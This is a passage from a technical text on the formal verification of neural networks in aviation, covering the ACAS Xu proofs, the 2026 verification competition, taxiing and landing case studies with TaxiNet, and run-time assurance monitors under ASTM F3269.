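| Linear bounds | Proved | No answer | Yes | No |
| Case splitting with an exact linear solver | Proved | Proved | Yes | Yes |

Testing finds genuine counterexamples, but a tool that reports a property as proved because its tests found none is unsound.

### Why the cases multiply

A proof may need two cases for each neuron whose input can be positive or negative, so *n* such neurons can require 2ⁿ cases. For 300 neurons, that is about 10⁹⁰.

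Many combinations never occur. In the example, the inputs to the two neurons can't both be positive, which rules out one of the four combinations of signs. Bounds help too, because a neuron whose input is positive throughout *X* doesn't need splitting.

No known method avoids the explosion in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete, even for simple properties made of linear inequalities. Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to choose "true" or "false" for some variables so that every clause in a list, such as "*a* or *b* or *c*", contains at least one true item. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

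1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

is 1 when the clause is satisfied and 0 when it isn't. Adding the results for *n* clauses gives *n* only if all of them are satisfied. A tool that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach *n* would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a way to do that. (Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

This result concerns the worst case. It doesn't tell engineers how long a particular network will take.

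### Forty-five networks for collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers used a lookup table that gives advice for each combination of sensor measurements. The table needs more than two gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit on certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table. The networks need less than three megabytes in total.

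Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine. The network scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system then selects the one with the lowest score.

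Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for a network, because its output varies continuously and errors could lie between the tested points. Comparing the network with every entry in the table would be insufficient for the same reason.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. It represents each neuron by two variables, one before the ReLU and one after it, and temporarily allows values that are inconsistent with the ReLU. It then repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron into cases only after repairing it five times. After splitting about 10% of the neurons, it could often resolve the rest without further splits.

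Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The last column below gives computing time and excludes checks that ran out of time.

| Property, shortened | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 without an answer | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
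| 3. Close, ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 |
| 4. Close, ahead and flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3 |
| 5. Near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
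| 9. Nearby aircraft after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Far away, in a different region from property 6: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

The completed checks took about ten days in total. Checking the first property took about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, far fewer than 10⁹⁰.

The networks' developers decided that violating property 2 was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. That requirement was wrong, as it had been for the heading switch in Miller and colleagues' flight guidance system. The network violated property 8 because it disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

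A completed proof can cover less than its description suggests. Property 3 applies when the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft. The network's aircraft is flying at 980 feet a second or more and the other at 960 or more, so they are closing at 1,940 feet a second or more and will meet in less than a second. A strong turn, at three degrees a second, would barely change the aircraft's course in that time. The proof rules out an absurd answer in this situation, but advice has to come much earlier to be useful.

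The same problems are now much easier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools answered all 186 questions in the competition's ACAS Xu set, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each question had a time limit of 116 seconds, so a tool needed at most six hours for the whole set. The set applies the first four properties to all 45 networks, so it includes the five questions that Reluplex left open.

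The three tools ran on graphics processors, so better algorithms account for only part of the improvement. But the competition does show what splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

### The 2026 competition

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines adjustable linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, a coding assistant based on a language model.

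The largest network entered was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN solved all 194 problems in one set, whose networks have up to 37 million parameters and at most 308 inputs that can vary. These networks perform tasks inside computer systems, such as looking up database entries.

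A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, though. Another set used much smaller image classifiers with seven layers, and the best tool solved 38 of 60 problems. The organisers had deliberately included problems that α,β-CROWN couldn't solve in 1,000 seconds, so this isn't a typical success rate, but it shows that tools can fail on networks of modest size. One set contained networks rewritten to be harder to verify while still computing the same function.

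An engineer who wants to rely on these tools also needs to know how often they are wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect, a category that includes missing counterexamples. Agate had 955 incorrect answers, which its developer blames on a late programming error that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck had none.

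A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They can detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. They have therefore added problems with known answers, including 100 logic puzzles translated into networks much as in Katz and colleagues' hardness proof. Four tools solved all 100. Another set contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods.

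The 2026 competition also introduced a new format for writing properties that can refer to several networks at once. Engineers could use it to state that the outputs of a co-pilot's updated network never differ from those of the previous version by more than a certain amount. Proving this would replace some of the testing an update would otherwise need, at least within the chosen set of inputs.

### The European regulator's study

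In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint study called *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Its example was a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a wrong estimate would not directly affect the control of an aircraft.

EASA concluded that formal methods can help show that a learned component meets several parts of its guidance, including those on stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. It recommended no particular tool and said the methods needed further development before they could handle networks with many inputs. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite the study as an example of how a developer might use formal methods to comply with certification guidance.

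The competition includes three Collins networks that estimate remaining life, with properties of the following kinds:

- **Robustness.** Between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%, and the estimate must stay close to its original value.
- **Monotonicity.** If certain inputs all move in one direction, the estimate must do so too. For example, signs of greater wear should not lengthen the predicted life.
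- **If–then rules.** When the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 problems, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. These properties don't fully specify a bearing's remaining life, but engineers can justify them from what they know about bearings. That makes them more useful than a requirement that only compares the network with itself.

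"Robustness" has another meaning in aviation. Cofer (2023) uses it for how a system responds to inputs near the edge of its operational design domain, and compares them with the abnormal inputs that developers test under DO-178C. A proof about small changes to an ordinary input doesn't cover those inputs.

EASA says the cases in its parallel project, MLEAP, included drone collision avoidance and the transcription of air traffic control. The final report is now available, and EASA intends to use its findings when it writes rules for AI.

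### What a proof about a runway picture covers

The inputs to ACAS Xu and the bearing networks have a physical meaning, so engineers can describe *X* in feet, degrees or percentages. The imagined co-pilot's runway network takes pictures as input, and nobody can define the set of all runway pictures by a formula. Engineers can instead start from one recorded picture, *x₀*, and describe its neighbours.

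Suppose each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255. A local robustness requirement might be:

if no pixel of *x* differs from *x₀* by more than 1, then *N*(*x*) differs from *N*(*x₀*) by at most 2

where *N* gives the position of a runway corner in the picture, and the 2 is a distance in pixels. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, describes a similar requirement for networks that replace slower calculations: when the inputs vary by 5%, the output has to stay between set limits.

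A tool may be able to prove this requirement, but if the network marks the corner of a taxiway in *x₀*, the proof only shows that it will keep marking roughly the same place.

Engineers can easily repair this particular defect by replacing *N*(*x₀*) in the requirement with the corner's true position, calculated from a survey and the aircraft's location. A proof then shows that the network finds the corner to within two pixels in *x₀* and all its neighbours. A picture of 10,000 pixels can have as many as 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ neighbours, so testing could not replace the proof.

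But all these neighbours look almost the same as *x₀* to a person. When the aircraft moves forward or the light changes, many pixels change by far more than one step. At the edge of a white runway marking, shifting the image by one pixel can turn a white pixel dark grey. So neither the next picture from the camera nor a picture of the same runway in rain is likely to be among the neighbours.

Some researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. One set of problems in the competition tests networks that recognise indoor objects as a camera moves in a room. Three tools solved 99 of the 100 problems, and 93 of the answers were proofs. But the movements are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give examples of a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees. An aircraft approaching at 120 knots travels about two metres between pictures if its camera takes 30 a second. A runway is much farther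 away than the objects in a room, so its image changes less for the same movement, but the gap between the tested changes and those in flight is still very large.

Another approach uses a second neural network to generate the pictures. In a set of problems based on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, this second network receives the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. Its picture goes to the steering network. The combined network has only four inputs, so engineers can describe *X* in physical terms. The property to be proved is that the steering command stays close to that of a simpler linear model. Nine tools solved all 60 problems in 2026, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in the other.

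This is probably the most promising of these methods for runway detection, because a single proof can cover a range of aircraft positions. But the proof applies only to pictures the generator can draw. If the generator never learned to draw wet tarmac at dusk, no value of its four inputs will produce it. As with simulated images, engineers would need separate evidence that the pictures match those from the real camera.

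A robustness property for an object detector can also allow the output to change somewhat when pixels change. In one competition set, the property holds if at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The network is a simplified version of the YOLO detector and takes pictures of only 52 by 52 pixels. A network that detects runways would also need to put its box in the right place.

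Developers can train networks to make robustness easier to prove, but accuracy may suffer. One image classifier in the competition correctly labels 83.5% of its test pictures, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% that the label stays correct when each colour value changes by up to two steps out of 255. A similar network, trained for changes of up to eight steps, labels 57% correctly and was proved robust to such changes on 35%. These networks sort small pictures of everyday objects into ten classes, so the figures don't predict how well a runway detector would perform.

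The co-pilot's speech model presents a similar problem. A set of test problems called safeNLP checks whether a classifier recognises different wordings of the same sentence. A language model first converts each wording into 30 numbers. The verification tool must then prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in a box that contains all the wordings. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems, but in 662 of them the result was a counterexample, a point in the box that the classifier gets wrong.

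A counterexample may be a point in the box that corresponds to no actual sentence, so it doesn't necessarily reveal a mistake that a user could encounter. A proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the 30 numbers, and applies only to wordings that fall in the box.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most of these methods assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. As a result, the network on the aircraft does not compute exactly the same function as the one in the proof.

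Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 1.008 to 1.01. A proof that the sum is at most 1.009 holds for real numbers but not for the second calculation. Real computers keep more digits, but a neuron may add hundreds of terms, and different processors may add them in different orders.

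The verification tool has rounding errors of its own. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 of its main steps and reset the calculation when the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues write that this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee soundness.

The competition encountered this problem when tools disagreed. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly broke a constraint, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still receives its points, but the result doesn't count against a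 tool that claimed a proof. The organisers run every counterexample on fixed versions of the same software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results on another implementation.

One way to handle rounding is to prove something slightly stronger than the requirement. Suppose the requirement is that the output never exceeds *b*, and engineers can show that rounding never changes the output by more than *e*. If they prove that the real-number output never exceeds *b* − *e*, the computed output can't exceed *b*. For ACAS Xu, where the lowest score determines the advice, two scores have to differ by more than 2*e*, because rounding could raise one and lower the other. This works well for most inputs, since rounding errors are usually small. It can't work at a boundary between two pieces of advice, where the scores are equal, so the requirement has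 to allow either answer there.

A tool can also account for its own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The developers of PyRAT, one of the three tools that solved every ACAS Xu problem, say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. They don't make this claim for graphics processors, which PyRAT can use for large networks.

Katz and colleagues suggested two other remedies: repeating the important steps in exact arithmetic, or having the tool write out a proof for a separate program to check. Ladner and colleagues name the second as a long-term goal for the competition. The checking program could be much simpler than the tool, so a developer would have less software to justify to a regulator. Who or what wrote the tool would also matter less. A checked proof about the real-number network would still need the margin *e* to cover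 rounding on the aircraft's own computer.

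## From a proof about the network to a claim about the flight

A proof about the network alone doesn't show whether the aircraft will stay on the taxiway, which is what matters to passengers. The network is part of a closed loop in which the camera takes a picture, the network interprets it, the controller steers, and the camera takes its next picture from a new position. A correct network is neither necessary nor sufficient for this loop to be safe.

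A common test case is TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with 24 layers. It uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the line. A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer. The project's industrial partner supplied the safety limits, which require the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

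A simplified control loop shows why the network's accuracy isn't enough to determine whether the aircraft meets such limits. Suppose the aircraft's true distance from the line is *p*, the network estimates it as *q*, and once a second the controller moves the aircraft sideways by *kq*. The next distance is then *p* − *kq*.

- **Correct network, unsafe loop.** Let *q* = *p* and *k* = 2.1. Each correction overshoots, and the next distance is −1.1*p*. An aircraft that starts 1 metre off the line swings from side to side and is more than 8 metres off after 22 seconds.
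- **Imperfect network, safe loop.** Let *k* = 0.5, and let the network be wrong by up to 2 metres in every picture. An aircraft that starts within 2 metres of the line never goes farther out, because half its distance plus half the network's error is at most 2 metres.

### Reachable sets

To prove that the aircraft stays within its limits, engineers can calculate every state it could reach. Let *R₀* be the set of states in which it might start. The reachable set *R₁* contains every state it could be in one step later, *R₂* every state after two steps, and so on. If none of the sets from *R₀* to *Rₖ* contains an unsafe state, the aircraft is safe for *k* steps.

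Exact reachable sets are usually too complicated to compute, so tools compute larger sets that contain them, much as they bound a network's output. If a larger set includes an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive.

The excess can grow at each step. Take the simplified loop with a perfect network and *k* = 0.5, so that the aircraft halves its distance from the line every second, and suppose it starts within 1 metre of the line. A tool might first calculate that the correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5 metres, then add this range to the range of positions. This ignores the fact that a large correction to the left happens only when the aircraft is far to the right, so the tool calculates that the aircraft could be 1.5 metres from the line. The next step starts from this larger range.

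| Step | True greatest distance from the line (m) | Greatest distance the tool allows (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 5.06 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 11.39 |

After six steps, the tool can no longer rule out that the aircraft has left the taxiway, although the aircraft is within 2 centimetres of the line.

One remedy is to divide the positions into cells and analyse each separately. With cells half a metre wide, the tool calculates that an aircraft between 0.5 and 1 metre to the right of the line moves 0.25 to 0.5 metres to the left, and so ends up between 0 and 0.75 metres to the right. This shows that the aircraft never goes more than 1 metre from the line, but not that it gets closer, because the tool rounds 0.75 up to 1, the edge of the cell. With cells 0.1 metres wide, the tool can prove that the aircraft comes within 0.2 metres of the line.

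In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) divided the possible states of an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second into cells by distance and heading. For each cell, a network verification tool found the smallest and largest steering commands. They used these to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and marked a cell as possibly unsafe if any of those next cells was possibly unsafe. Using only two dimensions avoids the far larger number of cells that would come from dividing the range of every pixel.

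### The missing formula for the camera

Calculating reachable sets requires a formula for each stage of the loop, including one that gives the image for each position of the aircraft. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method models the wide range of images a system might encounter in the real world.

Researchers have tried four ways round this, and each proof depends on a different premise.

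| Approach | What the proof uses in place of the camera | Key premise |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric model | A formula for where the runway's edges appear | The real picture contains what geometry predicts and nothing else |
| Generative model | A second network that draws pictures | It can draw every picture that the camera might take |
| Probabilistic summary | A table of how often the network makes each error | The error rates stay the same, and each error depends only on the aircraft's current state |
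| Weakest assumption | A condition on the network's estimates | The network meets the condition in service, and the model of the aircraft is right |

### Drawing the runway by geometry

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) studies an aircraft that lands using a camera. It models the runway as two parallel lines and the camera as a pinhole. Each image is 16 by 16 pixels, and a pixel is 1 if a runway edge crosses it and 0 otherwise.

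They then rewrote this camera as a neural network, with weights calculated from geometry rather than learned. A ReLU network can't compute perspective exactly, because that requires dividing by distance. They avoided the division by describing the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway appear in the picture. They then connected this network to the one that controls the aircraft, producing a single network that maps the aircraft's state to a command and that existing tools can check.

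The camera network needs 68 neurons per pixel for each runway edge, or about 35,000 in total. It would need 136 million for a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.

The rest of the method works backwards from the flight to the network. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the states into 4,096 regions and calculated how far the command could differ from its value at the centre of a region without making the flight unsafe. This took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds for each size of difference they tried. A verification tool then had to prove that the network's commands stay within the permitted difference, which took 76 seconds per region on average. At that rate, checking all the regions would take about three and a half days. The researchers plot times for 100 random regions and for the first 500.

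The paper reports that the network is safe, but only in a narrow sense. The aircraft flies at constant speed and always points along the runway, so the network controls only its pitch. The search covers two seconds of flight, in 20 steps of a tenth of a second. It checks only that the aircraft avoids one unsafe condition, at a height of 200 metres and a pitch angle of one radian (57 degrees), and not whether the aircraft lands.

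Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that their model can't represent noise in the image. The model also has no taxiways or shadows, so it couldn't reveal that the imagined co-pilot's runway network mistakes a wet taxiway for a runway.

### Learning to draw the taxiway

The generative approach can include such details if they appear in the data. Katz, Corso and colleagues took 10,000 pictures in a flight simulator, all on one 200-metre stretch of runway. They used these to train a generator, like the one in the verification competition's taxiway problems, to produce a picture for a given distance and heading. They trained a second network to distinguish the generated pictures from the simulator's, and trained the generator to produce pictures that the second network would mistake for the simulator's.

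The verification tools couldn't handle this generator, so the researchers trained a simpler one to imitate it. They connected the simpler generator to the steering network and calculated reachable sets. They report a proof that, for every image the simpler generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to its centre within a few seconds.

To measure how much this leaves out, they took each recorded picture and found the closest one that the generator could produce. The two are rarely identical, and the proof doesn't cover a picture that is merely close. Engineers could try to extend it with a robustness proof, which would show that the steering stays safe for every picture within some distance *d* of any picture the generator can produce. That would cover real flights only if every real picture were within *d* of a generated one. But engineers can measure this distance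 only for the pictures they have, which all came from one runway in one simulator.

Each group has criticised the other's approach. Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that researchers have only tested learned image models on samples, with no guarantee that they represent the camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues object that complicated real scenes often have no exact geometric relation between state and image. Both objections are right, because the geometric model is exact but describes a scene too simple to be real, and the scene from a learned model is richer but not guaranteed to be complete.

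### Counting the network's errors

Engineers build a probabilistic summary by running the network on pictures taken from known positions and recording how often it gives each estimate. The summary leaves out the pictures themselves. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for TaxiNet with 11,108 pictures. They divided the taxiway into a central strip, within 2.7 metres of the line, and the areas to its left and right.

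| True position | Network reports left | Network reports centre | Network reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 31.9% | 68.1% | 0% |
| Centre | 0.2% | 96.2% | 3.6% |
| Right | 0% | 39.8% | 60.2% |

The network is much more accurate when the aircraft is in the centre, where a properly controlled aircraft spends most of its time. When the aircraft is too far left, the network classifies it as in the centre about two times out of three. The average accuracy over all the pictures could hide this error if most of them were taken near the centre line.

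A probabilistic model checker combines such a table with the controller and the aircraft's motion, and calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe state. The published model draws a new estimate at each step, using only the aircraft's current state, and draws position and heading errors separately. Both choices assume that errors are independent, which may not be true when the estimates come from a camera.

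Suppose a network misreads 1% of pictures, and three misreadings in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. If misreadings are independent, the chance that the network misreads three given pictures is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But wet tarmac that causes a misreading in one picture will probably still be there in the next. If a misreading persists to the next picture with probability 0.9, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, which is 8,100 times as high.

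The effect on a whole taxi run is also large. In both rows below, the network misreads 1% of pictures overall.

| Misreadings | Three given pictures | At least one excursion in 300 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 3,400 |
| Persist with probability 0.9 | 1 in 123 | About 1 in 5 |

A test that only counts misreadings can't distinguish these two networks, because both score 99%. Engineers need pictures in the order the camera took them. They can then measure how long errors last and include in the model's state whether the last picture was misread. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that simulations produce the TaxiNet pictures in sequence, so these measurements should be possible.

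### Deriving what the network has to get right

The fourth approach starts without the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues first checked the controller and aircraft with perfect estimates and found no violation, which shows that the controller alone is not at fault in their model. They then allowed the estimates to take any values, worked backwards from the unsafe states, and ruled out every estimate that would make reaching one unavoidable. The remaining estimates define the weakest assumption about the network, meaning that the aircraft is safe if and only if the network satisfies it.

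For example, suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand area and pointing to the right by more than about 12 degrees. It has to turn left. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates:

- position right, heading right (correct)
- position centre, heading right
- position right, heading straight.

The network can therefore misread the position as central or the heading as straight, but not both at once. This gives developers a requirement derived from the aircraft's safety, which they usually lack for a learned component. They can test the network against it using labelled pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses such conditions to help write requirements for networks.

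The error rates show how much this condition relaxes the requirement. In this situation, the network reads the heading correctly in 51.6% of pictures and as straight in 37.7%. If position and heading errors are independent, both estimates are correct only 31% of the time, but the controller turns left 74% of the time.

In the remaining 26%, the aircraft breaks a limit. With the same error rates, an aircraft that starts on the line and points straight ahead has about an 8% chance of breaking a limit within two steps, mostly because the network often misreads a straight heading as left and the controller turns right. These figures come from a very coarse model, in which a single turn moves the aircraft from the centre to the right-hand area, so we can infer little from them about a real aircraft.

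The calculation is cheap even with finer divisions. On a laptop, it took:

| Divisions of the taxiway's width | States in the model of controller and aircraft | States in the assumption | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 |

The heading had only three divisions throughout. These times don't depend on the network's size, because the calculation doesn't use the network's internal structure.

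### A guarantee with two probabilities

An error table estimated from a limited number of pictures is uncertain, and it may be wrong for a different airport. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address both problems in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They replace each error rate with a range that is likely to contain the true value, then run a model checker with the worst rates in these ranges. This guarantees, with confidence 1 − *α* in the data, that the chance of a safe run is at least 1 − *β*.

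For a new environment, they collect new data and calculate the probability, 1 − *γ*, that its error rates lie within the old ranges. If the rates are within those ranges, the guarantee of 1 − *β* still applies. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the new rates, but they weaken the guarantee because the model checker can use worse rates.

They tested the method on two small problems, neither involving an aircraft. In the first, an agent heads for a target whose position it estimates with artificial noise. With 95% confidence in the data, the guaranteed chance of success from the farthest starting point was 69%. In 1,000 simulated runs with the noise unchanged, the agent apparently always succeeded. Over-approximation probably explains much of the difference, since the result depended heavily on cell size. In a separate comparison, halving the cells' width raised the guaranteed chance from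 3.6% to 99.98%. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the main results, which used the smaller cells and the same confidence but never exceeded 84%.

When the researchers shifted the estimates enough to cut the success rate to about 50% or less, the probability that the new environment fitted the old ranges fell to zero, from 65–78% without a shift. They left out smaller shifts because they couldn't classify them with confidence, but an engineer would most need help with those.

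In the second problem, a simulated car uses pictures to find its position while climbing a hill. From two starting points, the guaranteed chance of reaching the top was 99.91%. At one of them, the car is already at top speed and about four steps from its goal.

Several assumptions would need attention before anyone used the method for an aircraft:

- The model draws the environment afresh at each step, so it has the same problem with wet tarmac as the TaxiNet summary.
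- The probability that a new environment fits is the median over all cells. Half the cells can therefore fit worse, and they may include the rare states near the edge of the taxiway. The theorem applies to a more conservative method, such as taking the worst cell.
- The printed algorithm adjusts its ranges for the number of possible estimates in a cell but not for the number of cells. The car problem has 1,008 cells. At 95% confidence in each, up to about 50 could be expected to have a range that misses the true rate, so the confidence doesn't extend to the whole model.

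### Proofs and tests in one argument

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines different kinds of evidence. Engineers write a contract for each component and support it with a formal proof, simulated tests or an explicit assumption. The tool calculates a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement, along with the confidence in that bound.

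One of their examples is a car that brakes automatically. It measures the distance to the car ahead with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. If two readings are accurate to within a metre, the median must be too, whatever the camera's reading is. Both guarantees applied in 35% of situations, so the researchers could prove that the distance was accurate in those and spend all their testing time on the other 65%.

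| Example | Situations covered without tests | Bound from testing the whole system for 8 hours | Bound from ScenicProver in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Drone flying along a wall | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

The braking bounds have 99.8% confidence and the drone bounds 99.9%. For the car, 15 minutes of testing with ScenicProver beat eight hours of testing the whole system. Much of this gain comes from trusting the manufacturers' guarantees, and it disappears if they are wrong.

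ScenicProver doesn't need to assume that components fail independently. If the distance is accurate in at least 96% of runs and the brakes work in at least 99%, the tool adds the maximum failure rates, 4% and 1%, to establish that both conditions hold in at least 95% of runs.

Combining two results with 99.9% confidence into one with 99.8% assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. The assumption matters little here, because adding the two 0.1% chances of being wrong gives almost the same answer without it.

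The tests treat each complete simulated run as one trial, so they correctly count an error that persists through a run, provided the simulator produces such errors. The drone example represents a lasting condition well by keeping the quality of satellite reception constant throughout each run. The braking example simulates its camera by adding a small random error to the true distance. It has no real vision network, so it does not test for the persistent mistakes a network might make.

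### A proof about a simulator

All these results concern simulated systems. The taxiing pictures came from simulators, the landing camera's view consisted of two perfect lines, and Vin and colleagues state that their test results are sound only for the simulated system. They leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. A regulator could therefore learn little from a correct proof of this kind about how the aircraft would behave on a wet taxiway at dusk.

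Because the proof makes its premises explicit, engineers can test them or monitor them in service. They can compare real pictures with the ones that geometry or the generator predicts. They can also drive along a surveyed taxiway and check the network's error rates. The validation step that Peper and colleagues propose gives a numerical result for this check.

But testing a premise has the same statistical limits as testing the aircraft. If a condition such as wet tarmac lasts for a whole taxi run, engineers have to count runs, not pictures, as independent samples.

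The reply is strongest for the weakest assumption, which requires no model of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues also derived a version that refers only to the network's estimates, so that a monitor can check it without the aircraft's true position. The check works even though the estimates may be wrong, because the monitor has the aircraft's starting position and the controller's response to each estimate, and can calculate from these where the aircraft should be. When the taxiway is divided into three, the seven states of the assumption match the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach in the model.

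The monitor therefore relies on a model of the aircraft's motion instead of a model of its camera. Engineers can usually measure how an aircraft responds to steering much better than they can describe everything its camera might see. But a crosswind or a slippery surface could gradually move the aircraft away from its calculated position, and the monitor would need another sensor to detect this.

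The monitor can also interrupt a taxi run often. In the probabilistic model, the chance of at least one interruption approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although more slowly for the more accurate of two versions of TaxiNet.

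## Checking the co-pilot during flight

In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor checks an untrusted function and replaces its output with a safe fallback when the aircraft approaches a limit. Engineers have to decide beforehand what the fallback will be, because an aircraft can't stop in the air as it can on a taxiway.

The main standard comes from the standards organisation ASTM International and has the number F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes these parts:

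| Part | What it does | Example in the imagined co-pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function (untrusted) | Does the normal work | Flies the approach using the runway network |
| Input manager | Checks data before the trusted parts use them | Compares two measurements of height |
| Safety monitor | Decides whether a limit is near | Compares height and descent rate with a minimum |
| Switch | Passes on the output that the monitor selects | Disconnects the network |
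| Recovery function (the fallback) | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Levels the wings and climbs |

ASTM wrote the standard for uncrewed aircraft but says it may suit some uses in crewed ones. A human can replace the untrusted function or the fallback.

### What engineers still have to trust

The argument for this design is that whatever the untrusted function does, the monitor will step in before it causes harm. Engineers therefore need strong evidence only for the monitor, the switch, the fallback and the data these parts use. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues about drafting the standard's second edition, explains that these parts must meet the assurance level that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed. If the runway network does a Level A job, for example, its monitor must meet Level A. The advantage is that the monitor can be a short conventional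 program, for which DO-178C works.

Developers could also retrain the network without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that verifying the safety mechanism doesn't become harder as the untrusted function becomes more complex. But they don't regard the mechanism as a substitute for having some confidence in that function.

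The argument depends on three premises:

- The monitor can detect the danger.
- The switch happens early enough.
- The fallback is safe from wherever it takes over.

Nagarajan and colleagues require a suitable monitor and a suitable fallback at every point where the untrusted function operates. If either is missing, engineers have to add it or forbid the function from operating there. For example, a network's ability to find runways in fog is of little use if its monitor doesn't work in fog.

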